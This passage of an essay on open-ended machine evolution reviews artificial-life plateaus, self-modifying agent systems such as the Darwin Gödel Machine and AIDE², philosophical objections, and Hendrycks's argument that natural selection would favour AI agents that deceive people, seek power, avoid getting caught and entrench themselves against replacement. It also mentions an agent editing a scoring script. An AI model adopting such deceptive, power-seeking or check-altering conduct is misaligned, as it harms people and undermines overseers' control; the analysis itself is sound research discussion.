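Finally, some experiments may have been too short. In 60 percent of the BFF runs, no copier had taken over after 16,000 epochs, but takeovers were still happening late in other runs. More computing would help with such delays, but not with a population that has run out of possible forms.

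It is often hard to tell which limit a population has reached. When Cicala and colleagues doubled the number of niches and included harder polynomials, a 32-byte program evolved that calculates n⁶ + n² + n. This could not have been discovered with the original list of tasks, which stopped at cubics. Even cubics rarely evolved, so 32 bytes might have seemed too few for anything much harder.

These plateaus don't prove that evolution must always level off. Most of these worlds have short genomes, few kinds of resource and rules that never change, so a hundred failures among them may have the same few causes. Researchers have also raised some of the plateaus by changing the world. And life on Earth has evolved for nearly four billion years without levelling off, though it may still do so. Removing a plateau altogether is much harder than raising it, however. So far, a person has had to enlarge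 the world or add harder tasks each time, and the programs have not yet evolved a way to do that themselves.

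## Evolutionary search led by language models, and who expects it to be open-ended

The programs in Tierra and Avida changed at random. More recently, researchers have let language models write the changes. Several of the resulting systems evolve AI agents, and some researchers hope that systems of this kind will keep producing innovations without end.

### One algorithm, several systems

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, credit Joel Lehman and colleagues with first showing that evolution with model-written mutations can solve problems unlike those in the model's training data. Three later systems, FunSearch (2024), AlphaEvolve (2025) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), follow what Lo and Zhao call the same principle. In outline, the computer does this:

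1. It keeps an archive of programs and their scores.
2. It chooses a program from the archive as the parent.
3. A language model reads the parent's code and writes a changed version.
4. The computer runs the new version and scores it.
5. If the new version passes some standard, it goes into the archive, and the cycle starts again.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve programs to solve problems that people set. FunSearch worked on problems in mathematics, while AlphaEvolve has also made discoveries in scheduling and chip design. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, and each parent writes its successor.

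A language model can make several changes that only work together, such as adding a function and every call to it. Random mutation would almost never do this. Kumar and colleagues argue that some prior knowledge is crucial when most mutations produce broken programs, and that drawing it from a language model can speed up the search by orders of magnitude.

Model-written changes are directed variation, but they still often fail, so selection is needed to filter out many of them. Only 51 percent of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on one benchmark could still edit code.

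### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The title of Zhang, Hu and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the paper replaces them with tests.

They began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each iteration, a separate model read the records of a parent's failed attempts and suggested one general improvement. The parent then tried to build the improvement into a copy of its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, even when it scored lower than its parent.

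An agent's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. Suppose the archive holds three agents. X solves 50 percent of the tasks and has four such children, Y solves 40 percent and has none, and Z solves 20 percent and has none. Their weights are 0.100, 0.269 and 0.047, so X has a 24 percent chance of being the next parent, Y has 65 percent and Z has 11 percent. The rule favours good agents that the search has neglected. (It also excludes any agent with a perfect score, so an agent that solved every task would have no further descendants.)

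Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
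| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change handicapped everything that followed. Always choosing the best agent worked better but still fell well short of the full system. On SWE-bench Verified, two ancestors of the eventual winner scored lower than their own parents. A rule that always chose the best agent would have passed them over and so never produced their descendants, including the winner. Lenski's programs likewise reached EQU partly through mutations that were harmful when they first appeared.

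Self-modification also seems to matter, since the full system scored 10 or 11 points higher than the version in which the starting agent wrote every change. However, a full run on SWE-bench Verified cost about $22,000, while a run with the same number of iterations but without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report that progress without self-modification tapered off quickly, so spending more might not have closed the gap, but they did not test this.

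The Polyglot scores in the table also somewhat overstate the best agent's performance. They come from 50 tasks, of which it solved 38.0 percent. On the whole benchmark it solved 30.7 percent, while the starting agent's score hardly changed. Such a drop is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the top score is probably partly due to luck.

Some of the improvements worked with other models. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best agent from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent with the same model. On Polyglot, after the same substitution, the evolved agent solved 36.8 percent and the starting agent solved 35.6 percent, so most of the evolved agent's advantage disappeared.

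Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Every version of the Darwin Gödel Machine faced the same benchmark, so these flaws don't obviously explain the differences between them. But the best agent's score of 50 percent is not a reliable measure of how well it writes code. Faulty tests may also have affected which agents became parents, since an agent gets no credit for a correct solution that a test rejects.

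### AIDE², an agent that improves a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a task, such as training a model to be more accurate, and a fixed budget to spend on it. The agent repeatedly rewrites the code for the task, guided by a public score, and submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent itself. The system tests each new research agent on private data, which the research agent never sees, and keeps it if its average score is the highest so far.

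In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers at the same company, Weco AI, had developed over two years. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites.

The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in selection. One of them, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks. A version from the 47th step did better than the final agent on two of the four, as can easily happen when selection acts on an average.

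The evolved code contains useful features and at least one that is useless. The final agent keeps several search strategies going at once, whereas the original nearly always built on its best solution. It also sends the model a short summary instead of the full history, which made prompts about fifty times shorter on two benchmarks. A new rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had merely been lucky, but Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs and found that it had never changed a choice.

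One of the agent's changes patched the scoring script for a task, which had crashed whenever a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. Still, some of the rise in the grade may have come from the repaired script rather than better research, so the four outside benchmarks are better evidence of improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each step edits the most recently accepted agent. But the engineers' agent, rather than the improved research agents, did all the editing over the eight days, so the main run doesn't show that better agents are better at improving agents.

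Srikanth and colleagues put the agent from the 47th step in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but three runs each were too few to establish a difference, and more would have been too expensive.

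This gap in the evidence is important because diminishing returns could be offset if better agents made further improvement faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that this happens in coding, but AIDE² provides no evidence for or against it.

### A model that learns from its own teams

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² rewrite the software around a model without changing its weights. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) also change the weights. They start with Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, and use it as worker, judge and manager.

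For each research task, the manager writes instructions that tell a team of copies of the model who does what, in which order, and what each must report. The team does the task, the judge compares the result with the best one so far, and the manager revises the instructions. Only the best instructions are kept, so this is an evolutionary algorithm with the smallest possible population, one. Teams then repeat each task several times with the best instructions. The judge ranks their work, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the records of the best attempts, leaving out the instructions. The new model thus learns to do without instructions what its predecessor did only with them, which is a fairly pure form of Lamarckian inheritance.

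Over two cycles, the new model's win rate against the original on three test tasks rose from 53.9 to 69.9 percent. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 73 to 93 percent, although it was trained only on examples of work on the tasks. On four public research benchmarks, its score per unit of text written was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original's. This measure combines quality with brevity, so a model that kept the same score while writing a third less would reach 1.5 times the original's.

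A system that judges its own work may also reinforce its own mistakes, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They measured the final results with a stronger outside model and kept its judgements out of the loop, so the evidence for the gains doesn't rest only on the system's own scores. Two cycles are too few to show whether the gains would continue or soon level off.

### Inventing tasks and fighting rivals

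All of these systems work on tasks that somebody else has chosen. An earlier system, POET (2019), by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley, evolved the tasks too. It created obstacle courses for simulated walkers, evolved the walkers to cross them, and created new courses as the walkers succeeded. However, POET could create only obstacle courses, not other kinds of problems.

Competition can also supply new challenges, because an improvement in one competitor is a new problem for the others. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Kumar and colleagues studied it in Core War, a game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. Warriors can overwrite one another's code as well as their own.

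A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and altered the warriors. Its unaided attempts beat only 1.7 percent of human-written warriors on average. Kumar and colleagues then ran a separate evolutionary search against each of 294 human warriors. For 96 percent of them, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. So selection contributed far more than the model's initial knowledge of the game. But each evolved warrior was a specialist that, on average, beat or drew with only 28 percent of the human warriors.

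In the main experiment, each round evolved a new warrior to defeat the champions of earlier rounds, then added it to the opponents for later rounds. Later champions were better at fighting human-written warriors they had never faced, and one warrior beat 80 percent of them.

When Kumar and colleagues ran the process 96 times from different starting warriors, champions from different runs also grew more similar in their results against human-written warriors, although their code remained as varied as before. Within each run, the champions' behaviour changed less and less. One reason is that the latest champion makes up a shrinking share of the opposition. If a new warrior must face every earlier champion, the latest is half of the opposition in the second round and 1 percent in the hundredth.

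Fighting only the most recent champion would keep the challenge changing, but warriors then tend to form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Extending the list from one past champion to ten reduced the number of these cycles by 77 percent.

So an arms race doesn't guarantee endless novelty, even between programs that could in principle perform any computation. The tendency to converge was weak, and the trend that Kumar and colleagues fitted implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. They also used a simple set-up in which past champions never change. They suggest letting many agents evolve at once, which might give different results.

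### What people still decide

The four newest systems differ in how much people fix in advance:

| System | What judges success | Tasks | Model's weights | Extent of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark tests | Two coding benchmarks | Fixed | 80 iterations per benchmark |
| AIDE² | Scores on private data | Three families of AI research tasks | Fixed | 99 rewrites in the main run |
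| Lee and colleagues' system | The model itself | Eight tasks used in training | Change | Two cycles |
| Digital Red Queen | Survival in Core War | Defeating earlier champions | Fixed | 96 runs |

A fixed benchmark limits measured progress. If it has 200 tasks and the best agent solves 100, the record can rise at most 100 more times. Evolution could continue after that, since there are endless ways to write an agent that solves the same tasks, but the score could no longer show whether a new variant was an improvement. The system therefore could not keep producing adaptive novelty indefinitely, as measured by its own evaluator.

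A fixed model may impose a lower ceiling. Zhang and colleagues say that their system is inherently limited by its underlying model. *Dalek* (2026) recounts a similar result for STOP, an earlier system in which a program for improving programs is applied to itself. Its performance rose over successive iterations with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved its agents with models from 2024 and January 2025, so its results may not show how far the same method would get with today's models.

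The Darwin Gödel Machine is further restricted because it can't change its rules for keeping and choosing agents. In *Hyperagents* (2026), researchers made the procedure for modifying agents editable as well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls the results "fully open-ended systems". That seems premature, because the definitions of open-endedness concern what a system produces, and an agent could rewrite its own method of rewriting forever without producing anything new and useful.

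Evaluators can also evolve. Srikanth and colleagues mention 2026 work that evolves them together with the agents they score. This could remove the limit of a fixed benchmark, but someone has to make sure that the evaluators don't simply become easier to score well on. Lo and Zhao proved that an evaluator with the wrong target makes a population improve quickly in the wrong direction.

The systems have so far produced real but limited novelty. A programmer who studied the first few agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine might still be surprised by a later one and learn from it, so the system may look open-ended for a while under Hughes and colleagues' definition. But that definition requires the surprises to continue indefinitely, and a run of 80 iterations can't establish that. The Core War results fit open-endedness less well, because the champions' behaviour was already changing more slowly.

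There is also doubt about whether evolving an agent's software works much better than simpler methods. *Dalek* cites a 2026 comparison with equal budgets, in which automatically evolving the software around a model did not consistently beat giving the model more computing power when it runs. The evolved software also showed limited improvement on new tasks. These findings partly conflict with AIDE²'s results on outside benchmarks, and more comparisons are needed. Extra computing power has diminishing returns too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an analysis of 34 ways of using it, in which the largest gain was 7.1 points, at about twenty times the cost.

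### Who expects open-ended machine evolution

Predictions about open-ended machine evolution can mean that it is possible, likely soon or already under way. People who agree that it is possible often disagree about whether it is likely soon or has already begun.

Stanley and Clune are among the best-known advocates of the view that open-ended evolution in machines is possible. In 2017 Stanley, Lehman and Soros called open-endedness the "last grand challenge" of AI. In 2019 Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would produce general AI by searching for it instead of having people design each part. One argument for this is that evolution on Earth produced human intelligence without a designer. Another, from Stanley and Lehman, is that a search with a fixed goal often misses the necessary stepping stones because they don't resemble the goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive supports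 the second argument on a small scale.

Life on Earth shows that a physical process can keep innovating for billions of years, but it does not show that a process in a computer can do so at a cost anyone could afford. Organisms also evolved without an external evaluator or a list of tasks.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues went further, arguing that the ingredients already existed for AI that human observers would judge open-ended, and that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. Language models contain much of what people know and find interesting, which could keep a search from getting lost among trivial novelties. This is a reason to expect better results than Tierra's, but it is unclear what would happen once a search went beyond the knowledge that guides it.

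Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are concerned mainly with AI that evolves, whether or not the process is endless. They warn of "a new major transition in evolution" in the title of their 2026 paper, and the news release about it said that AI species evolving like organisms "may soon emerge". They are more guarded about timing in their reply to Boudry, whose own response is titled *Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat*. The word "yet" suggests that they and Boudry disagree more about what is happening now than about what is possible.

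Other researchers expect self-improvement to stall unless something besides the agent also changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports the argument that current systems are rigid where they most need flexibility, because people have hard-coded the procedure that improves them. On this view, an agent must be able to assess and adapt how it learns. In Lo and Zhao's model, there is also a limit to what search can add when no single attempt can solve much of a problem.

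The builders of these systems are unsure whether the search will be open-ended. Zhang and colleagues write of "a path that unfolds into endless innovation", but call it an open question whether a longer run would bring further gains. They suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, "as in true open-ended processes".

Selection among AI agents has already begun. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents vary, inherit their parents' code and leave different numbers of descendants depending on how well they perform. This is a breeder scenario, since people chose the tests and the rule for reproduction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI's demonstrated help with research from reliable, sustained and highly autonomous self-improvement, which it considers uncertain because of AI's current limitations on long, complex tasks.

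Open-ended evolution is an even stronger claim. Soros and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the challenge was not close to being fully solved, and none of the newer systems has run long enough to overturn that judgement. These systems have made it more plausible that machines could evolve for much longer than Tierra's programs did. But to show open-ended evolution, a system would have to keep producing useful new kinds of ability after it had exhausted its original tasks, without people giving it new tasks.

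## Philosophical assumptions behind the expectation

No experiment has settled whether machines could evolve without limit, so people who expect it also rely on general assumptions about evolution and machines. They may assume that natural selection works in any material, that evolution tends to produce complexity and intelligence, and that it would repeat what it did on Earth. They may also assume that a computer can contain all the possibilities evolution needs, and that a machine can evolve in its own right rather than as somebody's tool. One can accept some of these assumptions and reject others.

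### Whether the material matters

In his 1983 essay *Universal Darwinism*, Richard Dawkins argued that complex life on any planet, whatever its chemistry, must have evolved by natural selection, because no other known process could produce its adaptations. Daniel Dennett generalized the point in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He described natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure whose result depends on its steps and not on the material that carries them out. He called this property substrate neutrality. Long division, for example, gives the same answer in pencil, ink or chalk. Digital organisms support his view, since they meet Lewontin's conditions and evolve.

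In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) emphasises that engineers keep software as separate as possible from hardware, so the same program can run on many machines, whereas the two are tightly integrated in a living cell. Genes, for example, specify the proteins that copy and read them.

An animal also develops from an egg, which affects what a mutation can do. If a mutation lengthens the bones of a leg, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels usually grow to fit. The parts of an ordinary program don't adjust to each other in this way, so a mutation that lengthens one part may crash the program. Heredity and development in organisms may therefore have no close counterpart in machines.

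This is a good reason to doubt that selection would achieve as much in machines as it has in organisms, but not to doubt that it can occur in them. The details of a system clearly matter, since self-copying programs arose readily in Forth but never in SUBLEQ. Language models may narrow the gap between machines and organisms, because they can change several parts of a program together, which is part of what development does in an animal.

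### Whether evolution tends towards complexity

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life could have gone from simple cells to octopuses and people without anything pushing evolution towards complexity. Such a push is easy to assume from that history, but the first living things were about as simple as living things can be, so their descendants could become more complex but hardly any simpler. Gould compared this to a drunk staggering at random between a wall and a gutter. The drunk always ends up in the gutter, because the wall stops him from going any further the other way.

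Suppose that a large number of lineages start at complexity level 0, the minimum. At each step, every lineage has an equal chance of moving up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there instead of moving down. The expected results are:

| Steps | Average level | Most common level | Level of the top one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0 | About 33 |
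| 10,000 | 79 | 0 | About 330 |

The average and the top level keep rising, even though a lineage above the minimum is never more likely to go up than down. The minimum remains the most common level, much as bacteria still far outnumber animals.

Biologists call this a passive trend. In a driven trend, lineages well above the minimum would also increase in complexity more often than they decreased. Miconi gives examples of selection for greater and lesser complexity, and concludes that the overall growth of complexity in evolution is passive. Selection often favours simplicity. For example, tapeworms have lost their guts, and the programs in Tierra became much shorter.

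A passive trend could still continue forever. In the example, any level can be reached, but progress slows, so a hundred times as many steps raise the levels only about tenfold. The example also assumes that a viable form always exists one level up, which may not be true of a population of programs.

Stephen Jay Gould thought that if we could rerun the history of life, it would turn out very differently. The main argument against this view comes from convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in different lineages. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that convergence is so common that something like human intelligence was almost bound to evolve.

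Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, review some evidence for the convergent evolution of intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants are also highly intelligent. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food, without being trained to.

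Considerable intelligence can evolve repeatedly even without a general trend towards it. But the animals in which it evolved all inherited nerve cells, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, and perhaps other useful mechanisms that we haven't noticed. Human-level intelligence has also evolved only once. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following, as humans have done by causing mass extinctions.

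Machines need not face the problems that made intelligence useful to animals. Even in nature, intelligence has drawbacks, such as a brain that needs more energy and a body that takes longer to mature. If people copy a program because it is a small download, selection would work against any intelligence that made the file larger.

### Whether one success shows that another is likely

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both used human evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible. They reason that if a blind process produced intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish this from the narrower argument that evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers could repeat what evolution did. Both arguments assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve.

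The history of life on Earth can't directly confirm this, because only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to ask the question. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Either way, every intelligent species would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show which possibility is true.

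How much this observation selection effect weakens the argument depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and intelligence evolves either on 900 of them or on just one. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of some class of observers. If that class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis.

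Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers like us. If every planet with intelligent life has the same number of observers, this favours the first hypothesis by 900 to 1. With the figure of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it would outweigh almost any other evidence. Even if other evidence made extremely hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable, we should still be almost certain that intelligence evolves more easily than that. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observations.

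Those who accept only the Self-Sampling Assumption can still learn from traits that observers don't need. If echolocation evolved on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets like ours, finding it here multiplies the odds of the second possibility over the first by 100. Octopus intelligence arose outside the human line of descent, so it is useful evidence for the same reason.

The timing of human evolution provides further evidence. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps in a row within time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through. Of the planets that complete all $n$ steps in time, the share that do so this early is therefore about

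$$0.8^n$$

For seven steps this is 21 percent, which matches a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. For a hundred steps it is about two in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, although we can't tell from the model how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but don't destroy it.

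Even if intelligence wasn't especially hard to evolve, repeating the process might take too much computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution of all the world's nerve cells in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed about 10¹⁶. An engineer could reduce the computing needed by rewarding intelligence directly, skipping the evolution of immune systems and using simpler environments, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵.

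Researchers who evolve AI agents today avoid most of the computation needed to repeat biological evolution, because they start with language models trained on human writing. If there were hard steps on the way to human intelligence, such a model may benefit from them without repeating them. But this makes the argument from evolution less relevant. The evolution of intelligence from the first nervous systems is weak evidence about whether a lineage that starts from a language model will become more intelligent than people, and direct tests of its members are better evidence.

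### Whether a computer can contain the possibilities

One argument that computers can contain everything evolution needs comes from physics. According to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If so, a large enough computer could in principle simulate a living planet, including whatever evolved there.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reply that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that a simulation would require equations and starting conditions that we can't obtain. A human brain alone has about 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings.

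The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli raise a different objection in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021). They ask how many uses a screwdriver has. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Each use depends on what the user needs and what else is available. No rule leads from one use to the next, so Kauffman and Roli conclude that no algorithm can list them all.

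Evolution also finds new uses for old structures. Kauffman gives the example of the swim bladder, which helps fish control their depth and which he says evolved from the lungs of early fish. Once it existed, a worm or a bacterium might also live in it. Kauffman and Roli think nobody could have deduced these possibilities from a complete physical description of the lung. Nobody could therefore list in advance all the possibilities open to life, whereas a program works within a set of states that its programmer has defined. Jaeger, who has written on this subject with both of them, says that organisms live in a "large world" of ill-defined problems, while algorithms operate in a "small world" where everything is already well defined.

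But natural selection doesn't need a list of uses. If an air-filled sac helped a fish float and so leave more offspring, the sac could spread without anyone having foreseen its use. Kauffman and Roli's argument and the undecidability theorem of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues both limit our ability to predict evolution, but neither by itself shows that an unpredictable process can't happen in a machine.

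The objection is more serious for a simulated world, in which objects have only the properties the programmer gave them. If a simulated screwdriver has a length and a weight but can't conduct electricity, no creature in that world will use it to cause a short circuit.

Machines that act in the physical world don't have this limitation. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an experiment in which they evolved real electronic circuits to produce an oscillating signal. Some of the circuits used parts of the circuit board as an aerial and picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating the signal themselves. The researchers had chosen the goal, but they hadn't included an aerial among the parts. Evolution towards a goal imposed from outside can therefore produce a new use that nobody listed, though one such discovery doesn't show that evolution would keep producing them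 without end.

### Whether a machine can evolve for itself

Jaeger's main objection is that machines don't maintain themselves. A cell makes its own proteins and membranes, maintains the conditions in which they can form, and controls what enters and leaves. Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis. Jaeger considers it the basis of agency, because an organism that must keep rebuilding itself has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to continue existing. An algorithm's instructions, data and objectives ultimately come from people. He thinks true agency is extremely unlikely to arise in algorithms, and predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

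Viruses show that evolution doesn't require this kind of agency. A virus has no purposes and can't make its own parts, so cells have to copy it. Influenza viruses still evolve so quickly that manufacturers regularly have to update the vaccines. The RNA molecules in Spiegelman's test tube also evolved without having purposes.

A defender of Jaeger could correctly reply that viruses evolve only because cells maintain themselves. Programs similarly depend on computers, power stations and the people who look after them. Programs can still evolve despite this dependence, although it makes them easier for people to stop.

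The phrase "evolve for itself" can therefore describe either a unit of selection or an agent that acts on its own behalf. A virus is a unit of selection, but it doesn't act for the sake of its survival. Jaeger's argument is about the second sense. Whether selection could eventually produce agents of that kind from programs is a separate question. Living cells presumably arose from chemicals that had no goals, so programs' initial lack of goals doesn't rule it out.

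In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Landgrebe and Smith argue more broadly that artificial intelligence equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. They reason that computers run mathematical models, and that nobody can adequately model the complex systems that produce intelligence. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say machines will never have a will either, because a will can't be modelled mathematically.

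Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, and that past data therefore can't adequately represent the situations a machine will meet. A process is ergodic if the long-run average for one system is the same as the average across many systems at one time. The fluctuating populations in Lewontin and Cohen's example were also non-ergodic, since their average size grew while almost every population died out.

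Landgrebe and Smith also distinguish machines from organisms. In the first edition of their book, quoted by Hawley (2022) in *The Robots Are Coming*, they say that living systems produce energy-storing molecules, which allow them to survive and reproduce. Inanimate systems need an external supply of energy, which doesn't lead them to survive or reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith add that we can't model even a single-celled archaeum, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact.

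In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings accept that nobody could engineer a complete emulation of the human brain, but suggest that people might build something simpler that copies itself and evolves. They imagine an inorganic civilisation that engineers bacteria, some of which drift to Earth in frozen matter and eventually evolve into humans. They consider the story highly improbable, but it shows that intelligent beings could descend from an artefact whose makers had no model of intelligence. They define an "evolutionary machine" as the offspring of a lineage of machines shaped by replication, mutation and survival.

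Landgrebe and Smith deny that such a machine is possible. They argue that engineers build every machine from a model with a fixed phase space, the set of all states the machine can be in, and that an evolutionary system has none. In a review of their book, Simon (2023) lists evolutionary character among the features by which they define complex systems.

If evolution means natural selection, Landgrebe and Smith's denial is mistaken, because populations of programs in Tierra and Avida have evolved that way. They could still be right that these programs can't evolve in the same open-ended way as organisms, but the lack of a mathematical model doesn't establish this. Dog breeders have never had a mathematical model of a dog, and natural selection produced the human brain without any model. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* makes a related criticism, that their book shows only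 a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and that a perfect model may not be necessary.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training material. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would be a strong counterexample if correct, since nobody had solved the problem before.

### Which assumptions the expectation needs

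Machines can evolve only if natural selection works outside living matter, and experiments have already shown that it does. Machine evolution doesn't require purposes, a tendency towards complexity or a complete list of possible forms.

Evolution can continue without limit only if useful new variants remain within reach, either in the physical world or in a simulated world whose possibilities don't run out. None of the five assumptions guarantees this. Unlimited evolution doesn't require a general push towards complexity, since the top level in the random walk rises without one, and it doesn't require anyone to compute the possibilities in advance.

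The prediction that evolving machines will surpass human intelligence also assumes that intelligence would help them leave copies, and that selection or design could produce it from where the machines start. Human evolution gives moderate support for the idea that intelligence can evolve, but it doesn't show that any particular population of machines would evolve it.

To continue evolving without people, machines would have to maintain themselves by repairing their computers, obtaining energy and manufacturing replacement parts. They might do this without being alive in Jaeger's sense, but a program that can only copy itself would stop evolving when its computer broke down.

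## Whether selection would make machines selfish

Samuel Butler, who predicted the supremacy of machines in 1863, thought machines would probably treat people kindly because they would depend on people for their existence. Some AI researchers expect the opposite. Boudry and Friederich quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who warned that if people program advanced AI incorrectly, natural selection will favour the systems that put their own survival first. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued for this view in detail in 2023.

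"Selfish" in this debate describes behaviour, not motives. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest spreads its own genes and leaves the other bird with fewer surviving young, without needing any ill will. An AI system is selfish in the same sense if its behaviour helps it spread in ways that harm people or other systems.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will strongly influence AI, and that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. His reasoning has four main premises:

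1. Competition: companies and armed forces want the most effective AI agents they can get. Those that hand over more decisions to AI will beat more cautious rivals, and the pressure to keep up will weaken safety measures.
2. Variation: there will be many different agents, because a bank, an army and a private person want different things from them.
3. Retention: new agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate whatever works.
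4. An advantage for selfish systems: some agents will spread more than others, and the traits that help them spread will include harmful ones.

He concludes that the most influential agents will tend to deceive people, seek power and follow weak moral rules.

The second and third premises are fairly safe, since families of open models already show both variation and inheritance. The fourth is the most open to dispute. To support it, Hendrycks compares an agent instructed not to break the law with one instructed only not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and has some extra options. If those options are sometimes profitable, its owner will do better, and other companies will want an agent like it. Similarly, an agent built into all of a company's daily operations is harder to replace and so is likely to last longer, and neither kind of agent has to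 want to survive for this to happen.

Selection can also favour helping others. Animals help their relatives, who carry many of the same genes, and some help unrelated animals that are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people. AI systems would be much more closely related to each other than to us, and once they were far more capable than us, we would have little to offer in return.

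In the example of the two agents, the less scrupulous one spreads only if its owner usually avoids being caught or the punishment is small, so the argument depends on weak enforcement. If courts reliably fined the owner more than the agent earned by breaking the law, companies would prefer the law-abiding agent, and selection would favour obeying the law.

### Domestication

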